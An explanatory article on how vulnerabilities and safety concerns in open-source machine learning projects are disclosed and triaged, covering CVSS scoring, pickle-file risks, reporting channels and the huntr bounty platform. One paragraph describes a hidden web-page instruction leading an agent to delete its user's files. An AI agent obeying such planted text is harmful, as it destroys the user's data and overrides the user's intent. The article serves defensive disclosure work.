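# How safety concerns are reported and triaged in open-source machine learning projects

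## What can be reported, and how software flaws are usually disclosed

Open-source machine learning projects publish the software, trained models and data behind AI systems so that anyone can use, inspect and change them. But a bug may let a stranger take over a server, a download may carry malware, or a model may give dangerous advice. Anyone who notices such a problem can send the project a safety concern, meaning any report that its code, packages, models or data could cause harm. Someone then has to triage the report, which means deciding whether it is real, in scope and new, how severe it is, and who should act on it.

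Developers and security researchers have long used coordinated disclosure for flaws in program code. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it once a fix is ready or an agreed period has passed. Machine learning projects adopted this practice from other open-source software. It suits some of what they publish but works poorly for the rest, partly because a machine learning project consists of many separate parts controlled by many different parties.

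### The parts of a project and who looks after them

| Part | What it is | Example | Who can change or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library code | Building blocks for training and running models | PyTorch | The project's maintainers |
| Inference engine or server | Software that loads a trained model and answers requests | llama.cpp, vLLM | The maintainers; whoever runs a copy controls its network access |
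| Agent | Software that lets a model act on a computer or in online accounts | OpenClaw | The maintainers; the user decides what it may touch |
| Package | A bundled release that an installer downloads | A PyTorch release on the Python Package Index | Maintainers with upload rights; the index's administrators |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training | A model page on Hugging Face | The account that uploaded them; the hub's staff |
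| Dataset | Text, images or other examples for training and testing | A dataset page on Hugging Face | The account that uploaded it; the hub's staff |

A maintainer is a person with authority to review and merge changes. A model hub is a site where people publish and download models and datasets, and Hugging Face is the best known.

One chatbot can depend on parts from most of these rows. A company might run vLLM, which calls PyTorch, to serve a model that one laboratory trained and a hobbyist then compressed and uploaded under another name. A person who sees the chatbot misbehave may not know whose part is at fault. The people responsible for the parts also differ greatly in how much work they can take on. Companies pay engineers to work on PyTorch, but groups of one or two people develop most open-source code, according to *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures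 with Open Source Software* from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. Many of these people are volunteers, and there is no guarantee that they will provide security support.

### Three kinds of concern

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do something the software's security is meant to prevent. Suppose an inference server is meant to let strangers send prompts and nothing more, but it reads a length from each request without checking it. An attacker could send a false length, make the server write past the end of the memory set aside for the request, and run their own commands on the machine. Developers could fix this flaw with a few lines of code.

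A package or model file can be compromised even when the project's source code is sound. For example, an attacker might steal a maintainer's password for the package index and upload a release that copies users' access keys to a remote server, or upload a malicious model under a name that resembles a popular one. Secrecy doesn't protect users in these cases, because the attacker already knows about the compromise. Users need the file removed quickly and a prominent warning.

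A model can behave harmfully without a coding error or an intruder. It may run exactly as coded and still recommend a dangerous dose to someone who asks about a medicine. People who work on such reports often prefer the word "flaw", which covers any behaviour that is unsafe or differs from the documentation.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. If a hidden instruction on a web page causes an agent to delete its user's files, the model followed an instruction it should have ignored, and the software also gave it the power to delete. Maintainers and reporters often disagree about whether that counts as a vulnerability.

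### From private report to public fix

OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, a handbook for maintainers, describes the usual process for disclosing a flaw like the one in the inference server.

A researcher who finds a flaw checks the project's security policy, usually a file named SECURITY.md, for where to send a report and what to expect. The report should include the affected versions, the steps that trigger the flaw, the relevant lines of code if possible, what an attacker could gain, and any date by which the researcher intends to publish. On GitHub, if the maintainers have enabled private reporting, submitting a report opens a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a record that only the reporter and the maintainers can see at first. They use it to discuss the flaw, work on the fix and publish the result.

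Maintainers should acknowledge the report within a day or two. This tells the researcher that a person has the report, without conceding anything. A maintainer then follows the steps to see whether the server fails, ideally using a proof of concept, which is a script or file that demonstrates the flaw. OpenSSF asks whether the fault compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. If it does not, the maintainers tell the researcher that the software is working as intended, or that the fault is an ordinary bug for the public tracker, and explain why. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) puts the time to review and evaluate one report at between one and eight hours.

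A confirmed vulnerability needs a severity rating. The standard one is the CVSS score, from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 of the standard, for a flaw whose effects stay within the faulty component, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

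C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56 if the loss is high and 0 if there is none. If the impact is zero, so is the score. The inference server's flaw is reachable over the network (0.85), easy to exploit (0.77), and needs neither an account (0.85) nor a victim's help (0.85). Exploitability is therefore about 3.89. With all three losses high, impact is about 5.87 and the score is 9.8, which the standard labels critical. If the same memory error were in the code that reads model files, a victim would first have to open a malicious file on their own machine. The attack vector would be local (0.55), the user interaction value would drop to 0.62, and the score would fall to 7.8, which is rated high.

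The reporter may propose a severity score, which the maintainers may revise. Neither side knows how a given user has set up the software, and Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that only the person who bears a risk can really rate it. A flaw scored 9.8 on a server behind a locked-down network may matter less than one scored 7.8 on a laptop whose owner downloads models every day. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, advises projects to have a clear explanation, a proof of concept and a severity rating before they pass a flaw to the person who will fix it.

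Meanwhile, the reporter and the maintainers agree on an embargo, the period during which they keep the vulnerability secret. The maintainers write the fix in private, because anyone can read a public repository and could work out the attack from an unfinished fix. This means fewer people look at the change. OpenSSF also warns that GitHub's private copies do not connect to a project's automated tests, so maintainers must run those themselves, which is a lot of work for a library that has to support several kinds of graphics processor. If cloud companies offer the software as a service, the maintainers may warn them shortly before the public, though every extra recipient raises the risk of a leak.

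The flaw needs a name before publication. A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-12345 (an invented example), lets advisories, databases and scanners refer to the same vulnerability. The CVE Program, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors, authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign these identifiers, each for a defined range of products. CISA counted more than 460 CNAs in September 2025. GitHub is a CNA, and many projects hosted there request an identifier from within the draft advisory. MITRE, which manages the programme's administration, assigns identifiers for flaws in open-source projects that no other CNA covers.

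On the chosen day the maintainers release the fixed version and publish the advisory, which lists the affected versions, the remedy and the reporter's name. The CVE record also enters the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. For years security teams relied on NIST staff to add a severity score and product data to each record. NIST still lists every CVE, but since 15 April 2026 it has added data only for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order classes as critical, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Where a CNA has already supplied a score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own, according to The Hacker News (2026). Users of a machine learning library outside these categories may therefore get only the information that the project and its CNA provide.

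A fix protects users only once they install it. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, distinguishes two delays before that happens. The first occurs when other products contain the faulty component and their makers have not yet adopted the fix. The second is the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users. Both apply to PyTorch and llama.cpp, which many other programs include.

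### The 90-day limit and why it is shrinking

Several customs limit how long a flaw is kept secret. They developed because, as OpenSSF recalls from "past bitter experience", many suppliers left their users exposed when there was no deadline. The mailing list through which Linux distributors share unpublished flaws allows at most 14 days of secrecy. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, publishes after 45 days even if no fix exists. Project Zero adopted 90 days, and Google (2015) called that term middle-of-the-road when extending it to the rest of the company. Ninety days became the familiar figure, and it is about the longest that anyone offers by default.

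The deadline lets researchers and maintainers make a trade. The researcher delays publication in return for cooperation, credit and the certainty that the flaw will become public. The maintainers give up control of the date but get time to work before most attackers know where to look. Users have no say, though the arrangement exists for their sake. They unknowingly run vulnerable software for up to three months and then, if all goes well, receive the warning and the fix together. Many researchers will extend the deadline for a project that keeps them informed. The CERT guide to disclosure, which OpenSSF quotes, treats any stated period as "the starting point of a negotiation process rather than a hard deadline".

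Coordinated disclosure assumes that nobody else will find a flaw while it is kept private, and AI tools have undermined that assumption. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with almost no exceptions and without the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a fix. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. She explains that several parties now often discover the same bug, that attackers can derive an exploit from a published patch almost at once, and that her team finds too many flaws to negotiate each date. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the AI company's own deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to reports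 made from 1 January 2027, and Anthropic will still agree to a longer schedule if a flaw cannot be fixed in time.

Some maintainers would go further and make reports public immediately. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes a process "bursting at the seams", in which trying to keep so many reports private leads to accidental leaks. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, argues that public reports would let a wider community help. His colleagues objected that AI searches are still slow and expensive, so it is far from certain that someone else will find the same flaw. For now, he advises only against unnecessary embargoes. Shorter deadlines also carry risks. Vendors told Project Zero that a tight deadline could push its bugs ahead of more serious ones from other sources, and that suppliers who cannot meet it might stop trying.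 The second concern seems strongest for small projects run by volunteers in their spare time.

### Where machine learning strains the procedure

Some model files are closer to programs than to data. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding the object. Some of those instructions make the loader fetch a named function and call it with arguments from the file. Restoring complicated objects requires this, but whoever creates the file chooses the function. If they choose one that runs operating-system commands, those commands run as soon as somebody loads the file.

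PyTorch saved models this way for years. Its loader now accepts only a restricted set of object types unless the user overrides the setting, and a newer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and a description of their layout. But old files remain in circulation, and some models come with their own Python code, which a user must agree to run. The program that reads a data-only format can also contain a memory error like the one above. Maintainers may answer a report about a malicious pickle file by saying that the format works as designed and that users should load only files they trust. Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their models. By checking the signature, a user can confirm who made a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the maker was honest.

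Nearly every step of the procedure works poorly for harmful behaviour. A model's answers depend on millions or billions of numbers, and no single number contains the bad medical advice. Developers can train the model further, but that may also change its answers to unrelated questions. They can add a filter, but it protects only the people who install it. Reproducing the problem means measuring how often it occurs, because many models choose their words partly at random and may give the dangerous answer once in twenty attempts. The severity formula doesn't help much either. Bad advice leaks no data, alters no files and stops no server, so C, I and A are all zero, and the score is zero even if a patient is harmed.

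Nobody can recall published model weights or old versions of a library. But library users can install a replacement that does the same job, and a scanner can match the library's name and version number against an advisory. Copies of weights can't be matched this way, because people download them, train them further, compress them, merge them with others and upload the results under new names. If the original publisher withdraws a model or issues a better one, those copies don't change. OpenSSF advises projects that cannot fix a flaw to disclose it anyway and document it well, since users are better off knowing. That advice is harder to follow for weights, because a published prompt that draws out dangerous instructions may keep working on every copy that nobody has replaced.

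## Choosing where to send a report

A reporter can usually choose among several channels, which differ mainly in who can read the report and how soon it reaches someone able to act. The choice matters a great deal for an unpatched vulnerability, because attackers can read a public report as soon as maintainers can.

| Channel | Who sees the report | What it costs the reporter | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
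| Public issue on GitHub | Everyone | A few minutes and an account | Ordinary bugs, attacks already under way, requests for a private contact |
| Private GitHub form | The project's administrators and security managers | An account and a full write-up with a proof of concept | An unpatched flaw in a project that has switched the form on |
| Security email | Whoever reads the mailbox | Little at first, though the reporter may have to encrypt the message and chase a reply | An unpatched flaw, if the project prefers email or the reporter has no GitHub account |
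| Company response team | The company's security staff and the engineers they bring in | A web form, and possibly less direct contact with the maintainers | A project that a company owns, or a flaw that reaches several of its products |
| Hub discussion page | Everyone | A few minutes and an account | Broken files, poor documentation, problems that are already public |

### Private and public channels in practice

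The private form gives a report the most structure. According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, the reporter must by default supply a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact. They can also tick a box to declare that AI helped find the flaw or write the report. When they submit the form, GitHub adds them to the draft advisory and credits them, and they can open a private copy of the code to start on a fix.

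GitHub also limits the number of reports to protect maintainers from spam. In any 24 hours, one person can send up to 5 reports to a single project and 25 across all projects. By default, a project accepts 10 in total during that time, but its maintainers can change this limit and exempt reporters they trust. Ten worthless reports could therefore block a later, serious one from someone who isn't exempt.

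A report sent through GitHub's private vulnerability reporting form may go unread, because GitHub alerts administrators and security managers only if they watch the project and have turned notifications on (GitHub, *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository*). Many projects also don't offer the form. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 2,581 GitHub projects that had appeared in security advisories or bug bounty reports, and 76.1% had the form switched off.

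Maintainers who use the form tend to like it. One participant in *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024) called it "very comfortable and very easy to use", and several prepared fixes in the private copies. But participants complained that GitHub's security features still require too much manual work. Nine survey respondents and six interviewees mentioned public issues as a channel for vulnerabilities.

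Email needs no GitHub account and works wherever a project keeps its code. But the message has no fixed form, and the reporter can't follow its progress. They may not even know whether the address leads to a team or to one person who has since left. Intermediaries can add delays. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious model file run commands during conversion. The initiative, which buys vulnerability reports and passes them on, sent this one to another organisation's bug bounty programme on 14 October 2025. It asked for updates four weeks later, and on 18 December it published the flaw as a zero-day, meaning one without a fix.

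On Hugging Face, a reporter can easily publish a report by mistake. When someone clicks "Report the repository" on a model page, picks a reason and writes a description, the site opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A complaint about a single comment goes to the company's moderators instead. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* says that a model's owner can also disable discussions, lock a thread, or permanently hide a comment.

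Users can also report concerns to Hugging Face privately. The company's *Security* page gives an email address for security questions. Brigitte Tousignant, its head of communications, gave Transformer a separate safety address for reporting harmful content, published in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Staff may still discuss the outcome of a private report in public. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the Hugging Face staff account no-mad told the owner of a hosted app that the company had flagged it because of a private report, and asked the owner to remove the offending images.

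These routes are not obvious to newcomers. Jo, in *Where can I report security problems?*, asked on the company's forum whom to contact about a possible flaw, worried that posting the details there might be unwise. In a July 2026 letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how people can notify it that a hosted tool has produced intimate images of them without their consent.

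### A company's policy and a volunteer team's policy

RAPIDS is NVIDIA's collection of open-source libraries for data science on graphics processors. Its *Security* policy asks reporters to start with a web form that goes to NVIDIA's company-wide product security team, which it calls the fastest path to triage. The second choice is email to the same team, and the third is GitHub's private form. Reporters must include a reproducible example and state the impact and affected versions. NVIDIA would also like to know whether reporters want to write the fix themselves. The security team then coordinates triage, repair and publication. The policy sets no deadlines of its own and refers reporters to NVIDIA's general response process.

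llm-d, which runs large language models across many servers, relies on what its maintainers call "community volunteers" to investigate reports. llm-d's *Security Policy* directs reporters to a private mailing list. The maintainers promise to acknowledge and analyse each report within three working days. If the remedy is simple, they expect to publish about seven days after the report, and otherwise within a few weeks. They negotiate the date with the reporter but keep the final say. They also explain when to write. Someone who is unsure how a vulnerability affects llm-d should send it anyway, but someone who wants help with secure settings or updates should not. A flaw in another project that llm-d depends on should go to that project, if it has a process for receiving reports.

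The llm-d volunteers commit to dates, while NVIDIA's policy doesn't. This may be because the volunteers look after one project and can publish once it has a remedy, whereas NVIDIA's team may have to check whether the same flaw affects other products. A reporter to NVIDIA gets a paid team and a tracked case, but no deadline like llm-d's three working days, after which a reporter knows whether to send a reminder. The policies don't show how quickly either team actually answers.

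### Whether reporters follow the policies

GitHub introduced the SECURITY.md file in May 2019. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong et al., 2025) studied its use in 679 Python projects with at least one entry in GitHub's advisory database. Of these, 303 (45%) had a security policy, compared with only 7% in an earlier study of popular GitHub projects. The share was probably higher because every project in the 2025 sample had already dealt with a vulnerability.

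Email was the main channel and the only one offered in 41% of the policies, compared with 22% for links to outside sites such as bug bounty platforms and 13% for GitHub advisories. A fifth of the policies offered more than one channel, and three sent reporters to public issues.

The researchers then looked for people who had ignored these instructions, and found 787 public security issues in 58 projects whose policies already named a private channel. They attributed most of these issues to outsiders, but in their own figures, people with no formal tie to the project opened 44%, and members, past contributors and other insiders opened the rest. The count probably overstates the problem too, because the researchers searched for issues with labels such as "security" or "risk", which maintainers also put on routine hardening work. Their printed example, a request for multiple access tokens per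 user, reads more like a proposed feature than a leaked vulnerability.

Some people open a public issue because they can't find a private way to report a vulnerability. For *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 711 public issues that mention SECURITY.md and discarded 190 that bots had written or that had little to do with the file. Of the remaining 521, 414 (79.5%) asked the project to add a policy or pointed out that it had none. Users of huntr, a bug bounty platform, opened 250 of them, presumably in many cases because they had a flaw to report and didn't know where to send it. Even a project with a policy can leave people unsure. Five issues asked how to report a vulnerability, and some users could not tell whether to follow the file or use GitHub's private form.

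There is little evidence that adding a security policy makes a project safer. Kancharoendee and colleagues used OpenSSF's Scorecard, an automated check of security practices, to compare projects with and without a policy. Those with a policy scored higher on eight of ten measures. Termphaiboon, Kula and colleagues (2025) followed up 460 of the same projects in *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* and found that those with a policy relied directly on an average of 5.98 other packages, against 4.25 for the rest. Perhaps larger and busier projects are more likely to write a policy and to have other good habits.

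### How much people report in public

Since private reports stay hidden until publication, researchers can mostly count only public posts. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected such posts about machine learning projects in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. They started with the 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one like and one download in January 2025, and found 8,972 links from the models' pages to GitHub projects. After removing 86,421 posts by bots, they had about 2.2 million discussions, issues and pull requests from the two sites.

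Only about 1% of these contained a word such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". To find security posts without such words, the researchers labelled 723 posts by hand and trained several small language models to recognise them. They tested the models on 100 random posts that contained none of the keywords. Eighteen concerned security, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 82 times. The researchers therefore ranked the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which gives no credit for that strategy:

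MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of posts the model correctly marks as security-related and as unrelated. FP is the number of unrelated posts it marks as security-related, and FN is the number of security-related posts it misses. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

A fine-tuned version of distilBERT, a small model from 2019, performed best, with an MCC of 0.79. The researchers also tested larger open models without training them, giving each one instructions and six examples. The best of these, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, scored 0.48. They left out commercial models, and the open ones date from early 2025 or before, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. The test also included only 18 security posts, so a handful of different answers would have shifted the scores noticeably.

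The researchers confirmed 445 posts as security-related by hand, and DistilBERT marked another 312,423. The total, 312,868, was about 14% of everything they had collected. Only 320 of these security-related posts, roughly one in a thousand, linked to a CVE identifier.

Some of the roughly 300,000 posts collected are not about security, so the total is not a count of unrecorded vulnerabilities. While drawing a sample to read closely, the researchers discarded 116 posts for this reason, 13.3% of those they checked. At that rate, about 271,000 posts in the full collection would remain. The actual rate may differ, because nearly half of the sample came from Hugging Face, while 97% of the full collection came from GitHub.

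The broad definition has a larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues counted any condition, hostile or accidental, that undermines the confidentiality, integrity, availability or trustworthiness of an AI system. A crash makes a system unavailable, so many crashes qualify. Incompatibility between files, software and hardware was the most common subject, appearing in 34.5% of the 753 posts in the final sample. In one case a model crashed because it did not recognise a file type, which most maintainers would call an ordinary bug. Excluding all the compatibility posts would reduce the total to about 178,000. That figure would leave out some posts that also raise a real security problem, but would still include memory leaks and service outages.

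The figure of 320 is also hard to interpret, because an unrecognised file type doesn't get a CVE identifier, and a privately reported vulnerability may have one without appearing in a public discussion. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many real vulnerabilities go unrecorded.

Still, people raise serious problems in these threads. The sample included 85 instances of unsafe file loading, the danger that pickle files pose. One post warned that users of the image-generation tool ComfyUI had exposed more than 1,000 running copies to the internet by copying a start-up option they didn't understand. Public discussion can also help once an attack has begun, as it did when users of the Ultralytics package discovered a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

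Posts about models and data seldom came with a solution. The researchers recorded 945 problems and 369 solutions for software, 164 problems and 33 solutions for models, and 77 problems and 6 solutions for data. A reporter may well be able to use a model's discussion page to reach the person who uploaded it, but that person may not have a fix.

### What a usable report contains

Maintainers need to be able to reproduce the flaw without guessing. The RAPIDS policy and GitHub's default form both require a demonstration and a statement of impact, and both items are also on OpenSSF's list. For a machine learning project, it helps to name the exact model file and revision, the hardware, and any setting that allows code from a model to run, since each can determine whether the flaw appears. If the concern is about a model's answers, the report should include the prompt, the number of attempts, and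 how many of them went wrong.

A recent flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, shows the need for care in describing affected versions and consequences. Prasanna Dabi found that one function saved a model's own Python code to the user's disk before asking for consent to run it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) at first listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. CERT/CC later added a statement from Hugging Face saying that the fault began in 4.57.0 and lasted until 5.16.1. Before that update, anyone with a version just above 5.8.1 could have thought they were safe.

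The company also disputed the severity. CISA had added a CVSS rating of 7.8, based on a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hugging Face put it at 4.3, because the code didn't run without consent and the only demonstrated harm was an unwanted file, a limited loss of integrity. The notice also warned that the library might run the saved code later, when the user loaded a model they trusted. Hugging Face replied that each revision of a model has its own storage path, so one could not be mistaken for another, and invited a proof of concept. Reporters can avoid some of these arguments by stating separately what they have demonstrated and what they only suspect.

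A reporter who used AI should also check whether the project allows it. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, 27.8% of the policies prohibited communication written with AI and 13.9% explicitly permitted it. Few gave clear guidance on using AI for security reports.

### What to do when there is no policy

If a project has no policy, the reporter first needs to find a private contact without revealing the flaw. Jonathan Gregson did this when he found a vulnerability in JSON5, a widely used library for reading data files. He opened a public issue to reach the maintainer, according to GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023). They tried another company's reporting service and never heard back, so the maintainer switched on GitHub's private form and Gregson sent the details there. The steps below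 follow the same approach and draw on GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*.

1. Work out which part is at fault: the library, the package, the model or the service around it. The report should go to whoever can change that part.
2. Look for a "Report a vulnerability" button under the project's "Security and quality" tab. A project can have the private form without a SECURITY.md file.
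3. If there is no button, check the README file and the project's website for a security address. If a company owns the project, try its response team.
4. If that fails, open a public issue that asks for a private security contact. Leave out everything about the flaw, including which function or file it affects.
5. Once someone answers, send the full report and state when you intend to publish.
6. If nobody answers, ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to make contact. GitHub considers it acceptable to publish after a period without a response.

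A coordinator can't force a company to reply. CERT/CC notified Hugging Face of the Transformers flaw on 4 August 2026 and still had no statement from the company when it published its notice on 1 September. Hugging Face released the fix eight days later.

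## Paying for reports through bug bounties

A bug bounty programme pays people for valid vulnerability reports. Most volunteer projects have no money for one, so an outside company may pay instead. Huntr, the platform whose users asked many projects for a security policy, did this for machine learning projects from 2023 until 2026. It paid people to find flaws, but maintainers did most of the work of reviewing and repairing them.

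### From any project to machine learning only

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020, and at first it took reports about any project on GitHub. By 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest CNA, according to Protect AI, a company that sells security products for AI systems. *Hacking AI System Takeover Exploit in MLflow* explains that Protect AI was already paying for reports about open-source AI tools on the platform. The company bought huntr in August 2023 and announced a first contest, with a $50,000 reward, for flaws in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

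The new owner limited the platform to AI and machine learning. In a Q&A for existing users, huntr told most other projects that it could no longer handle their reports. It would pay bounties already on offer only if someone validated the report by 30 November 2023. Rewards for machine learning projects could be larger, up to ten times the usual amount for a flaw that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data.

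The projects that huntr dropped had to find another private channel. The text editor Vim had advertised huntr's "money, swag and CVEs" on its bug form. Vim's maintainers replaced the link to huntr with a private email address in *Remove mention of huntr.dev since they do no longer support us*. Mautic, a marketing tool that had relied on huntr to manage reports and communication, moved to GitHub's private reporting form.

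### How a report moved through the platform

A researcher submitted a report to huntr through a private form and attached a proof of concept. According to huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, only the researcher, the maintainers huntr contacted and the site's administrators could read it. Huntr then asked the maintainer to accept or reject the report. If the maintainer accepted it, the researcher earned a bounty and the flaw received a CVE identifier where appropriate. If nobody responded, huntr's staff ruled on the report within 45 days of submission. They generally labelled it "informative" if it had no clear real-world impact.

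Huntr published reports automatically after 90 days, though maintainers could ask for a reasonable extension. It usually respected a maintainer's wish not to issue a CVE identifier, but reserved the right to overrule them if a flaw seriously endangered many users.

The guidelines also narrowed which reports counted. Huntr would probably mark a report as informative if it showed only that a library loaded pickle files, even though such files can run commands. It made an exception for software with a built-in server that let strangers upload a pickle file and take over the machine.

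Under huntr's *Terms of Service*, reporters assigned the rights in their reports to huntr and could lose the bounty if they discussed the flaw with the project elsewhere. Maintainers who signed up agreed to check reports promptly and to keep the conversation on the platform. But huntr usually notified maintainers whether or not they had signed up, which could create work for those who hadn't.

Finders and fixers of bugs were paid separately. Whoever wrote the accepted fix received a bonus, usually 25% of the finder's bounty. The finder's bounties below come from *scikit-learn / scikit-learn*, huntr's page for a widely used machine learning library. The last column shows the fix bonus at the usual 25%.

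| Severity | Paid to the finder | Paid for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $1,500 | $375 |
| High | $750 | $187.50 |
| Medium | $125 | $31.25 |
| Low | $20 | $5 |

Huntr did not pay maintainers to review reports. They earned nothing for showing that a claim was false, or for confirming a flaw that somebody else then fixed.

The bounty money came from huntr's own funds and from clients. Huntr's owner, Protect AI, also sold access to a vulnerability database, and it offered those customers details of fixed flaws an average of 31 days before they were published for everyone else. That helps explain why the company would pay for reports of flaws in software it didn't maintain.

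### What maintainers thought of bounty reports

The best evidence on how maintainers experience this arrangement comes from Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...* (2025). They first asked 51 maintainers who had confirmed vulnerabilities through huntr to list the benefits and burdens of reviewing reports, along with platform features they liked or wanted. They then asked 90 maintainers, including users of other bounty programmes, to rate the importance of each of the 40 resulting items. They also interviewed 17 people from the first group.

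To rank the items, they used a Bradley-Terry model, which turns ratings into weights. Within each category, such as benefits, the weights add up to 1. For two items with weights πⱼ and πₖ, the probability that a maintainer considers the first more important is:

P(j over k) = πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ)

Private disclosure ranked first of ten benefits, with a weight of 0.155. Project visibility, meaning that more people examine the code, ranked second at 0.142. The gap is small, as the formula gives only a 52% chance that a maintainer would put private disclosure ahead of visibility. Having someone else pay the bounties ranked only seventh, at 0.070. Maintainers can get private disclosure without a bounty, for example by switching on GitHub's free form, but the form doesn't by itself attract more people to study the code.

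The burdens looked different depending on whether the researchers counted mentions or compared importance.

| Burden | Maintainers who listed it, of 51 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters focused on money or CVEs | 12 | 0.141 |
| Pressure to review quickly | 12 | 0.113 |
| Difficulty testing a fix | 5 | 0.112 |
| Overstated severity | 9 | 0.096 |
| Low-quality reports or spam | 22 | 0.094 |
| Time spent reviewing | 10 | 0.066 |
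| Duplicate reports | 6 | 0.043 |

Spam was the complaint maintainers thought of most often, but they rated bounty hunters' motives as a bigger problem. Ten interviewees blamed poor reports on hunters pursuing bounties and CVE identifiers. Eleven had received reports that exaggerated the severity, and seven mentioned supposed attacks that required the attacker to already be an administrator. One said that hunters selected the maximum for everything to see whether it would get through.

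A bounty also rewards whoever reports first. One maintainer received two reports of the same flaw. The second was much better, with code, screenshots and tests, but the first reporter got the credit. Another maintainer worried that bounty hunters now expected payment even when they reported a problem by email.

Fourteen of the 17 interviewees described no bad experience with the disclosure process itself, and several had learned about security from the people who reported flaws. That learning mattered because 38 of the 51 maintainers in the first survey had no security background.

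These findings describe open-source maintainers in general, because most of the recruitment drew on huntr's records from July 2021 onwards, and for most of that time the platform accepted projects of every kind. The first survey included only maintainers who had received at least one valid report. Leaving out those who had seen only worthless ones probably makes bounties look better. The surveys ended in May 2024, before the rise in AI-assisted reports that later led several projects to leave huntr.

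### Why projects turned huntr's reports away

Scikit-learn gained little from huntr. Its huntr page lists 11 reports, dated September 2023 to August 2025. Reviewers marked four as spam, four as not applicable and one as informative. Only one of the 11 shows a payment, of $125. On scikit-learn's public tracker, reshamas proposed in *DOC Managing huntr security vulnerability reports* that the project leave the programme because the reports were not useful and took up scarce maintainer time.

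Under that proposal, a reporter would first send scikit-learn a proof of concept and evidence of impact. If the maintainers judged the flaw important, the reporter could then claim a bounty from huntr. But huntr's guidelines required disclosures to go through its own process unless an administrator agreed otherwise, so anyone who reported to scikit-learn first risked losing the bounty.

MLflow is a tool for managing machine learning experiments and models. Its maintainers began closing all reports from bounty platforms without review, citing an "excessive volume of low-quality, AI-generated reports", including duplicates and claims they couldn't reproduce.

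The Apache Software Foundation described a similar change in *huntr.com discontinued*. Huntr had offered bounties for some of the foundation's projects, which bypassed Apache's own reporting process. Apache had occasionally looked at the reports as a courtesy, but then "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Apache suspected that other bounty programmes had closed or that more people were using language models. It also complained that huntr had no good API through which Apache's own software could manage the reports. Apache told huntr about the problem and received no response.

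Apache added that people had also used AI to help write most of the reports sent through its own unpaid channel, but that those from huntr seemed especially sloppy. If so, AI alone doesn't explain the poor quality, and the prospect of payment probably made it worse. But Apache published no figures, and the two channels may have attracted different people for other reasons. Apache invited huntr's reporters to check their findings against the relevant project's security model and resubmit them without a bounty.

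Huntr can also issue CVE identifiers, which left one project with the work of disputing one. In March 2025 huntr published an identifier for Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, with a high severity score of 7.7. According to the record, an attacker could make the server contact any address. According to Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-7959* (2026), only an administrator could change the address, and the setting was meant for connecting to internal servers. The project complained on 8 July 2026, and huntr withdrew the identifier eight days later. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7959* (2025), an entry in a separate vulnerability database, confirms the rejection.

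The false record had stood for almost 16 months by then. Huntr's page continued to show the report as valid and awaiting a fix, and Open WebUI was still asking for a correction in August. In *CVE-2024-7999*, Open WebUI describes another identifier that huntr assigned, published and withdrew after 26 days without contacting the project.

Under its security policy, Open WebUI now accepts reports only through GitHub's private advisories. Its maintainers argue that an organisation can create an identifier in days, while removing a wrong one takes months of writing to everyone who copied it. Huntr responded much faster, in eight days, but Open WebUI found that another company's database still listed nine withdrawn records as active, including several from huntr.

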